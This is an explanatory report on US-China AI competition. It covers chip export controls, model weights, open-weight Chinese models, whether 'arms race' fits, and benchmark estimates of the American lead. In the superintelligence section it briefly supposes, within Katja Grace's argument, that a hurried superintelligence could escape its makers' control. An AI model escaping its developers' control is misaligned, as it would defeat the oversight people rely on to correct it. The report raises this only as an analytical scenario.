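# The US-China AI arms race: how the competition is framed and what it means for technology transfer

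## Chips, models and export law: the background

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and politicians, executives and journalists often call the competition between them an arms race. Much of the dispute concerns technology transfer, in which one organisation or country acquires another's ability to make or do something, lawfully or not. In 2014 China's government set out to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. US export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, and since 2018 the US government has tightened them to keep the most advanced chips and the means of making them from China. The stated purpose is to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of rival capabilities, including those for defence and intelligence, according to *U.S.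 Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

### How developers make and run a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared test scores on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, had the highest score of any publicly available model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind.

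A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish. The developer's software then feeds in a stretch of text, has the network predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of such examples, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else.

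Developers call this stage pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the next stage, post-training, people write example answers or rate the model's attempts, and software checks its solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The developer then adjusts the weights again to make good answers more likely. Post-training needs less computing than pre-training and more human labour, although developers increasingly replace some of that labour with machine-generated examples.

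Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion of them, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At one byte each, they take up about three terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The product of months of work by a building full of chips can therefore be carried in a pocket or sent over a network, and whoever has the weights can run and alter the model without repeating the training.

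Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights, but chips must process each question through the network to produce an answer. A developer therefore needs compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, for as long as the model is in use. One answer takes a minute fraction of the computing that training took, but a popular model has many users, and the newer reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, which multiplies the work per question. A developer that is short of chips can train less and can serve fewer customers with what it has trained.

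Training a model and running it also favor somewhat different hardware. After earlier American restrictions, Nvidia produced the H20, a modified version of its H100 chip, for China. The H20 has fewer processing cores than the H100, but its memory makes it well suited to running models, according to the Congressional Research Service. A limit on chips for training may therefore leave a buyer with decent chips for running models.

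After finishing a model, a developer must decide who gets its weights. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the model's answers, through an app or an interface that customers' programs can call. Others publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Developers cannot recall published weights, and people who download them can remove safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source.

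### From chip design to user

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia, the American company that leads this market, designs its chips but owns no factories. It sends the designs to foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies, and the most advanced designs go to TSMC in Taiwan. In China, the telecommunications company Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC is the main foundry.

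Foundries in turn depend on the companies that build their machines. The best known is ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch government blocks their export to China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, this should in principle stop Chinese foundries from making chips of the two- and three-nanometre generations. ASML's position is the standard example of a chokepoint, a stage of production controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off.

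Engineers need specialised software to lay out a modern chip, and American companies such as Cadence and Synopsys sell it. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service regard this memory as a key obstacle to China's production of advanced chips. Samsung and SK Hynix, two of its main makers, are South Korean. American policy therefore depends heavily on other governments, and Washington had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment closer to its own.

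Finished chips go into servers in data centres, where thousands of chips work together as one machine. Some AI developers own their data centres, while others rent processing time remotely from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Developers train their models in these data centres and often run them there too. A model's users may be on another continent and not know where the chips are.

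### The main developers

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and none of them releases the weights of its strongest models. The Chinese developers that come up often are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax.

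These Chinese companies commonly publish their models' weights. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, note that Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from a single Qwen generation in 2024, and that Z.ai and Moonshot moved from a mixed strategy to a more open one. Customers can therefore choose between closed American models and open-weight Chinese ones. The Chinese models cost less and can run on the customer's own machines, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

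The division between closed American models and open Chinese ones is only approximate. Google and Meta publish some models, and Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Chinese developers may sell access to a new model before they release its weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Alibaba announced a similar gap of about a week for its Qwen3.8-Max in August, according to Zhang Yiyi (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*.

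Chinese companies are well ahead in the open part of the market. Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, counted more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models over six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Zhang Weilan (2026) reported the figures in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, but repeat downloads alone are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. However, the four highest-scoring models in the ranking that Mozilla reproduced for 1 September 2026 were closed, and the next four were open.

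### How American export controls work

The main American law in this area is the Export Administration Regulations, which cover purely commercial goods, goods with both civilian and military uses, and some of the less sensitive military items, along with related software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Most trade under the Regulations needs no licence. According to the summary for exporters in BIS (2020), whether a shipment needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The exporter must work this out before shipping.

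A company in Taiwan that builds a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips and sells it to a software company in Shanghai needs a US licence, even though TSMC made the chips in Taiwan and the server flies directly from Taipei to Shanghai. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, sorted by technical characteristics, and since October 2022 the H100 has been above the performance limit for chips going to China. The item and the destination are enough to require a licence, even if the buyer is an ordinary firm that wants to build a customer-service program.

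American law applies to this example through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a direct product as the immediate result of using a technology or a piece of software. A foreign-made chip can fall under the rule if its makers used listed American technology or software to produce it, or if they produced it in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American tools, so in practice it is hard to make an advanced chip outside the rule.

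The foreign direct product rule has several versions. The one for advanced computing applies only to chips and computers above a set performance level. BIS first wrote it for goods bound for China or Macau, later widened it to every destination, and kept that scope when it revised the rules in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign-made chip bound for a friendly country may fall under the Regulations without needing a licence.

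Another version of the foreign direct product rule applies to particular customers and depends on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations it considers a risk to American national security or foreign policy. Controlled items may not go to these organisations without a licence, and goods that would otherwise need no licence can require one. Huawei and SMIC are both on the list. For certain listed companies, including Huawei, the rule has no performance threshold, so a foundry anywhere that uses the American technology specified in the rule to make even a modest chip for such a company comes under American law.

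A weakness of listing companies by name is that they can reorganise. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium with Chinese government backing, and reportedly transferred some of its research teams and design capability with it. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS did not list Honor, so it could resume partnerships with American suppliers.

BIS may approve a licence application, refuse it or attach conditions, so a licence requirement does not amount to a ban. The agency can also be strict with a customer over one technology and lenient over another. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it reportedly approved licences for exports worth more than $100 billion to Huawei and SMIC, though sellers may have shipped far less than the licences allowed.

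Export controls developed around goods that cross borders, and they fit some important parts of AI badly. A company in Shanghai that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing. BIS (2026) announced a rule on such remote access on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. Model weights have posed a different problem. In January 2025 BIS added them to its list of controlled items, defining them as numbers within a model that help determine its outputs. The control covered only closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It was part of a larger rule that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 revision removed the entry for model weights.

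China has also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which are needed for advanced manufacturing and for which other countries depend on Chinese suppliers. China can use these controls as leverage in negotiations. In July 2025, BIS dropped a new licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

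### The rivalry in outline

- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- **2018:** The US government begins to tighten its controls on chip technology for China.
- **May 2020:** BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei.
- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1, its reasoning model.
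- **August 2025:** BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.
- **July 2026:** China's leader, Xi Jinping, calls for open source and cooperation in AI at a conference in Shanghai.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts Chinese companies' remote access to American chips in data centres abroad.

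## What an arms race is and whether AI competition is one

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military strength rapidly, each in response to the other. *The Arms Race Phenomenon*, a 1971 article by the strategist Colin Gray, sets out the conditions for one. There must be at least two parties who regard each other as adversaries. They must be rapidly adding to their armaments or improving them. Each must also plan its forces in light of what the other side has done, is doing and may do next, in politics as well as in weaponry. The usual examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

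These conditions exclude a good deal of military spending. Two neighbours may replace their fighter aircraft in the same decade only because the old ones have worn out. According to an account in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, a collection of book excerpts, the political scientist Barry Buzan put arms racing at one end of a spectrum and ordinary upkeep of the military balance at the other, with a grey area between them. Fast technical change widens the grey area, because a state that only wants to stay up to date has to keep buying new kinds of weapon. Another difficulty, according to Gray, is that governments also arm for domestic reasons, which are extremely hard to separate from fear of a rival.

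### Richardson's model

Between the world wars the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who also worked on weather forecasting, expressed mutual reaction as a pair of equations. Let x and y be the sizes of two countries' arsenals:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the speed at which a country's arsenal grows. In the first equation, ky is the country's reaction to its rival. The country builds faster the larger the rival's arsenal (y) is and the more alarming it finds each unit of that arsenal (k). The term ax represents cost and fatigue, which slow the buildup more as the country's own arsenal (x) grows. The constant g stands for grievance, which includes any motive to arm even against an unarmed rival, such as ambition or an old territorial dispute. It can be negative if the two countries trust each other. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding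 constants for the second country.

The build-up stops when both speeds are zero. Solving the two equations for that case gives x = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). If grievances are positive, arsenals of these sizes are possible only when ab is larger than kl.

Whether the build-up settles depends on how ab compares with kl. Suppose the first country acquires one extra unit and keeps it. The second country builds until the added drag balances the added alarm, which takes l/b units. The first country then has reason to add k/a units for each of those, or kl/ab in all. If ab exceeds kl, this fraction is below one, so each round of reaction is smaller than the last and the build-up settles. If kl exceeds ab, each round is larger than the last and the build-up accelerates without limit. If the two are equal and grievances are positive, the arsenals also grow without limit, but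 at a steady pace.

Take a = b = 2 and g = h = 3, and start both countries with nothing. With k = l = 1, ab is 4 and kl is 1, and both arsenals settle at 3. With k = l = 3, kl is 9, and the formula for the resting point gives −3, an arsenal that no country can have. Nothing stops the growth:

| Time | Each arsenal if k = l = 1 | Each arsenal if k = l = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
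| 2 | 2.6 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 57.3 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 160.8 |

The costs and grievances are the same in both columns. Only the strength of each country's reaction to the other differs.

The model can also be applied to export controls. Let y be the Chinese arsenal, and suppose that a control on chips makes each unit of it more expensive, raising b from 2 to 3. With k = l = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the settled Chinese arsenal falls from 3 to 1.8 and the American one from 3 to 2.4. If the control also doubles China's grievance, h, both arsenals return to 3. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a measure meant to slow a rival can raise its costs, which leads it to build less, and also increase its hostility, which leads it to build more.

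Governments take years to notice a rival's programme and respond to it. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds this delay to a modified version of Richardson's equations. In this model, once the delay passes a critical value, a stable balance can turn into repeating cycles of build-up, exhaustion and renewed fear.

Gray came to think that simple action-reaction models described the Cold War badly. *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) points out that Soviet planners worked in five-year cycles and responded much more to the general level of American defence spending than to particular American weapons. Gray considered whether the arms race was "mainly metaphor", but concluded that one was under way, with the Soviet Union running and the United States jogging. Two countries can therefore be in an arms race without matching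 each other weapon for weapon, so the United States and China could be in one over AI even if Beijing does not copy every American programme.

### What journalists have called a race

The press uses the phrase much more loosely. *Mainframes* (2020), a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to measure how widely the phrase had spread. It searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It marked each passage that described AI development as a race between two or more actors, and sorted the passages by the comparison the writer used, such as an arms race, a Cold War or "Sputnik moment", a battle for talent, or supremacy in some region. It also recorded whether the writer was explaining the state of the world, urging a change in it, or criticising the race frame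 itself.

The number of articles that used the frame grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory, although a growing share urged action or criticised the frame. In the United States, people from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used the frame to urge action. Abroad, people from the French and Russian governments did so most often.

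The finding about 2015 is weak evidence about US-China rivalry. CSET also counted contests between companies, so an article about two American firms competing for customers could qualify, and the period ended before the chip controls of 2022. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a later review by He and Heeks, covers 62 scholarly publications that used the phrase "AI cold war" and appeared by 2024. He and Heeks did not systematically count uses outside the scholarly literature because there were too many documents. They trace the phrase to an October 2018 article in Wired and distinguish it from plain talk of competition. Speaking of a cold war means treating the other country as a threat that justifies exceptional measures and thinking about it in military terms.

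Politicians in Washington still frame AI competition as a race. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025 on "Winning the AI Race", he said that the United States should "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the remark as an example of how American politicians use the race to argue against rules for AI companies.

People who speak of an AI arms race may mean competition over military AI, commercial AI, superintelligence, or standards and markets. Some of these competitions fit Gray's criteria better than others.

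### Military AI

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations, steer drones and select targets. In this area, the United States and China meet two of Gray's conditions fairly easily. The American National Security Strategy of 2017 called China a "strategic competitor", and administrations of both parties have kept that view. According to He and Heeks, China's military has been moving towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare", while the Pentagon's AI strategy of 2023 aimed at "decisive superiority on the battlefield". There is also some evidence that the United States has reacted directly to China. Robert Work, the American defence official who set up Project Maven in 2017 to identify people and objects in drone video, was worried about China's military use of AI.

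The dispute is mostly about the speed of the build-up. The best-known case against the label is *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) by Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security. Scharre uses a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, defence spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race two or more comparable rivals raise it by more than 10% a year, sometimes by 20 or 25%, because of military competition. Scharre accepts that the United States and China may be comparable rivals, but argues that spending on AI is too low to meet the test. Bloomberg Government identified about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of the total. In a later podcast interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's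 share at roughly 1%.

The evidence for China is thinner. Analysts at Georgetown estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. None of these figures is exact, because AI is often one component of a larger system and, as Scharre notes, nobody can count AI systems the way naval attachés counted ships.

Scharre's figures show that AI is a small part of the American defence budget, but Wallace's test is about growth, and the figures do not show that AI spending is growing slowly. If the Pentagon had doubled its $5 billion in a single year, total defence spending would have risen by only 0.7%. Judged by growth in total defence spending, almost no software could be the subject of an arms race, however quickly armies adopted it. A better test would track military AI spending from year to year. The closest thing to such a series is from the analytics firm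 Govini, which found that Pentagon spending on AI, big data and cloud computing rose from $5.6 billion in 2011 to $7.4 billion in 2016. That is an ordinary growth rate of just under 6% a year before inflation, but the data are old and cover much besides AI.

Gray's wording is broader than Wallace's because it covers improving armaments as well as expanding them. This could include software, which can make an existing force much more effective at little cost. But every modern army improves its software, so if improvement alone were enough, ordinary modernisation would count as an arms race.

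Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma," a situation in which measures that make one state safer make others less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the term its standard definition in 1978. A security dilemma can exist without a surge in spending. If one side lets machines make more battlefield decisions to react faster, its opponent may feel obliged to do the same, and both may end up with less control over a war than they wanted. Scharre concedes that this contest over speed resembles an arms race in the biological sense, in which predator and prey evolve in response to each other. The disagreement over military AI is therefore narrower than the title of Scharre's article suggests. Scharre accepts that the rivals react to each other and that the result could be dangerous, and denies only that they are building up arms at an abnormal rate.

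### Commercial AI

Technology companies are doing the spending that Scharre could not find in the defence budget. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan as much as $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, based on the sum of figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Twice the Pentagon's 2020 AI budget would be less than 2% of that total. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of the money is for AI, but the planned rise of some 80% in one year is far above Wallace's range.

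However, the companies are mostly buying data centres to serve customers, and they are competing with one another. Alphabet would have reason to outspend Microsoft even if China had no AI industry. In Richardson's terms, the strongest reactions may well be between firms in the same country. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), similarly argues that past arms races had simple measures of who was ahead, such as the number of battleships or missiles. In AI, he argues, dozens of private companies follow the market, and revenue and market share measure their success better than any count of weapons.

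Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected on similar grounds in 2019. In a passage quoted in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019), Roff argued that competition in research, adoption and deployment across every sector of several economies is not really an arms race, even if warfare is one of those sectors. Roff also feared that military language could intensify the rivalry.

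Justin Sherman's essay for the think tank New America, *Reframing the U.S.-China AI "Arms Race"*, criticises the idea of winning. According to HSToday's summary, the phrase "arms race" implies that one country will gain enormously while the other is defeated, although the two countries' AI industries depend on each other. The phrase also treats AI as a single thing, when the word covers technologies too different for one general argument to settle every case. A better system for reading medical scans in Shanghai does no harm to a hospital in Chicago, but a better system for finding submarines could put the other country's navy at risk.

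Sherman accepts that competition in AI will affect military strength and world politics. Commercial growth has long had that effect. Scharre notes that Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by 7%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. A country may therefore have strong security reasons to care about commercial AI. But if every activity that makes a country richer and therefore stronger counts as arming, then steelmaking and schooling do too, and Gray's criteria no longer distinguish arms races from ordinary economic competition.

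### Superintelligence

Several leading American companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Spending on this goal is hard to examine separately because developers use largely the same chips and data centres for their commercial products. The competition might still be an arms race because of how a government could use the result. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers a superintelligence able to break nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. If such a system seemed plausible, China or Russia would have reason to see an American project as an existential threat, and might consider a limited attack on the data centres before the project was finished. Rivals would then respond to a data centre as they would to a new weapon, whatever its owner intended.

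That argument depends on a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overrule every rival. A US-China race also requires both countries to be racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that China may not be racing now, though it could feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. If only American companies are pursuing superintelligence, and are competing mainly with each other, the competition does not meet Gray's requirement of mutual military reaction.

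Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts raises a different objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). In an ordinary arms race, a country that stops building while its rival continues is worse off, so building makes selfish sense even if both would prefer to stop. Grace doubts that AI has this structure, because going fast is not clearly good even for the country that does it. If a hurried superintelligence would escape its makers' control, the country that built it first would gain nothing by being first. There could still be a race, because people can compete for a prize that will hurt them. Grace concedes that the companies say they are racing and behave accordingly.

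### Standards and markets

American and Chinese companies also compete to supply the models, chips and technical rules that the rest of the world will use. Chinese developers lead in downloads of open models, as described above, while American ones have the highest-scoring closed models. This contest is the least like an arms race, because a buyer in Brazil can use a Chinese model for one task and an American model for another, and both suppliers can gain as the market grows. Such buyers also strongly influence the outcome, which is one reason He and Heeks think a picture of two superpowers misrepresents the field.

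Selling AI services abroad still has military stakes, because a government that depends on them may fear that the supplier could spy on it or cut it off. Imported oil and telephone networks raised similar fears, but few people would have called the sale of either an arms race.

### Military use and state pressure in 2026

When Scharre wrote in 2021, it was fairly easy to tell military AI from commercial AI, but it has since become harder. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek (2026) reported that the Maven system, now supplied by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, reported that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. A model that Anthropic also sells to offices and programmers was therefore apparently used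 in an air campaign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision.

This weakens Scharre's argument that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and not a weapon like a missile. The comparison is still correct, but it matters less when the same model can do civilian work and, unlike a power station, help choose military targets with little conversion. Military AI budgets also become less informative, because commercial investment in the underlying model may now account for much of the cost of a capable military system. Counting all $740 billion as military spending would be equally misleading.

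Governments have meanwhile become more willing to pressure AI companies. Anthropic had sought assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*), although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. The government demanded military use of a commercial model on its own terms, but its power was limited. Anthropic refused, and the government responded by penalising it as a supplier. Unlike the British and German admiralties, which ordered the battleships they wanted, no government agency decides what Anthropic or Alphabet will build next year.

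Investors are also putting money into military technology. Bego (2026), in the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, describes a boom in companies that sell to both armies and civilians, and a "patriotic tech" movement that blurs the line between military and civilian technology. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, accepts the term "arms race", arguing that AI is changing what determines military power.

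The evidence from 2026 that AI matters militarily is much stronger than the evidence that Washington and Beijing are reacting to each other. American forces used Maven against Iran, and the quarrel with Anthropic was about conditions of use within the United States. Neither shows how fast China's armed forces are adopting AI, or how far American plans drive that adoption. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) still repeats Scharre's objections, and treats as unresolved whether countries are really reacting to each other or modernising in parallel. It adds that arms races are most dangerous inside an existing rivalry, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war.

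"Arms race" is the wrong term for competition in commercial AI, standards and markets. It would fit superintelligence only if both governments came to treat the technology as a weapon and to build it in response to each other. Military AI comes closest to an arms race because the two countries are adversaries, they watch each other, and their weapons are improving. Yearly figures for each country's military AI spending, including the cost of the commercial models used, would help more to settle whether the build-up is abnormally fast than further argument about whether AI is a weapon.

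## How large the American lead is and whether it could be decisive

American companies have the strongest AI models, but the size of the American lead depends on the measure, and a country can be far ahead on one and level on another. Model tests estimate the lead in months, while counts of installed chips show the lead in compute. Surveys show how far AI has spread through each economy, and military operations show how the armed forces use it.

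### Months behind on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, on which testers score different models. To measure the American lead in months, an analyst takes the best Chinese model and finds when an American model first matched its score. Raschka did this with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so Raschka estimated the lead at about three months.

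The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, or 52 days counting from 23 October, when Moonshot unveiled the model. Over the 29 days after the weights came out, the lag grew by a day every day although neither model changed, and it will keep growing until a better Chinese model comes out. A figure quoted without its date can therefore easily be a month out. Raschka was also measuring the lag of open-weight models, which matches the Chinese lag only because the best open-weight model is Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

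In cybersecurity the gap looks about twice as large. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The two estimates concern different Chinese models, tested on different tasks at different dates. The gap also depends on which American models are counted, and Raschka counts only those that anyone could use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. It released the comparable Fable 5 to the public in June. A comparison that includes restricted models therefore measures the gap from April instead of June.

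Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how much depends on the choice of test. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by a pseudonymous writer, measured its lag on two indexes, and Raschka measured it on a third:

| Index | Lag of Kimi K3 behind American models |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
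| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01, from early results) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Short programming jobs and agentic tasks make up more than half the weight of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. It was much weaker at advanced mathematics, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute nevertheless wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. People who had read only the rankings by everyday usefulness could reasonably have agreed. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found the model significantly worse than the latest American ones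 at cyber tasks.

CAISI, the American body, also has a way of putting all models on one scale. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI chooses the ability scores for models and difficulty scores for tasks that best fit all the results together, giving equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

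On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind. It scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, or focused on the kinds of task in well-known tests. Either way, private tests are the better guide to how a model will handle new work. CAISI has an institutional interest in American leadership, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

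Chinese models do not always lag most in cybersecurity. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, was about six months behind overall but only four in cybersecurity. The lag also seems to depend on the length of the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British testing body AISI, put GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It puts the overall lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

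All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A government planning ahead would rather know how long China will take to reach today's American level. In July scaling01 extrapolated past trends and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April release, or nearly nine if Moonshot or Z.ai kept to its own faster trend. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 within seven months, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview. The indexes differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that China caught up somewhat faster than forecast.

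Judging by the 2026 tests, American models are generally ahead by roughly three to eight months, and closer to eight on private tests and long tasks. Companies also keep stronger models for some time before releasing them, which adds an unknown amount to the lead.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and had said little about how it worked. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at release, which is the time between the two releases. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had taken seven months to match OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on a composite compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

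DeepSeek's R1 showed that a rival could reproduce a new method within months without instructions. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) attributes this to OpenAI's o1, which had already shown that the method worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model compute for longer before answering would make it more capable, but before o1 nobody knew whether this would work at scale. The paper adds that o1 moved part of the contest from chips to algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate with the hardware they had.

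Many people also took R1 to show that a frontier model costs about $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report stated that this total left out earlier research and experiments. The total also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Commentators then compared the price of one successful training run with American companies' total spending.

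Investors also concluded that AI developers would need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. But the biggest American buyers spent more on data centres that year and planned another large increase for 2026. A more efficient method lets a developer do the same work with fewer chips or more work with the same number, and the developers chose to do more work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. This was roughly the difference in the prices customers paid, which is a poor guide to how much either model cost to develop.

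R1 was also poor evidence that export controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the first American limits and legal to sell to China until October 2023. The stricter rules that followed had not yet had much time to make a difference.

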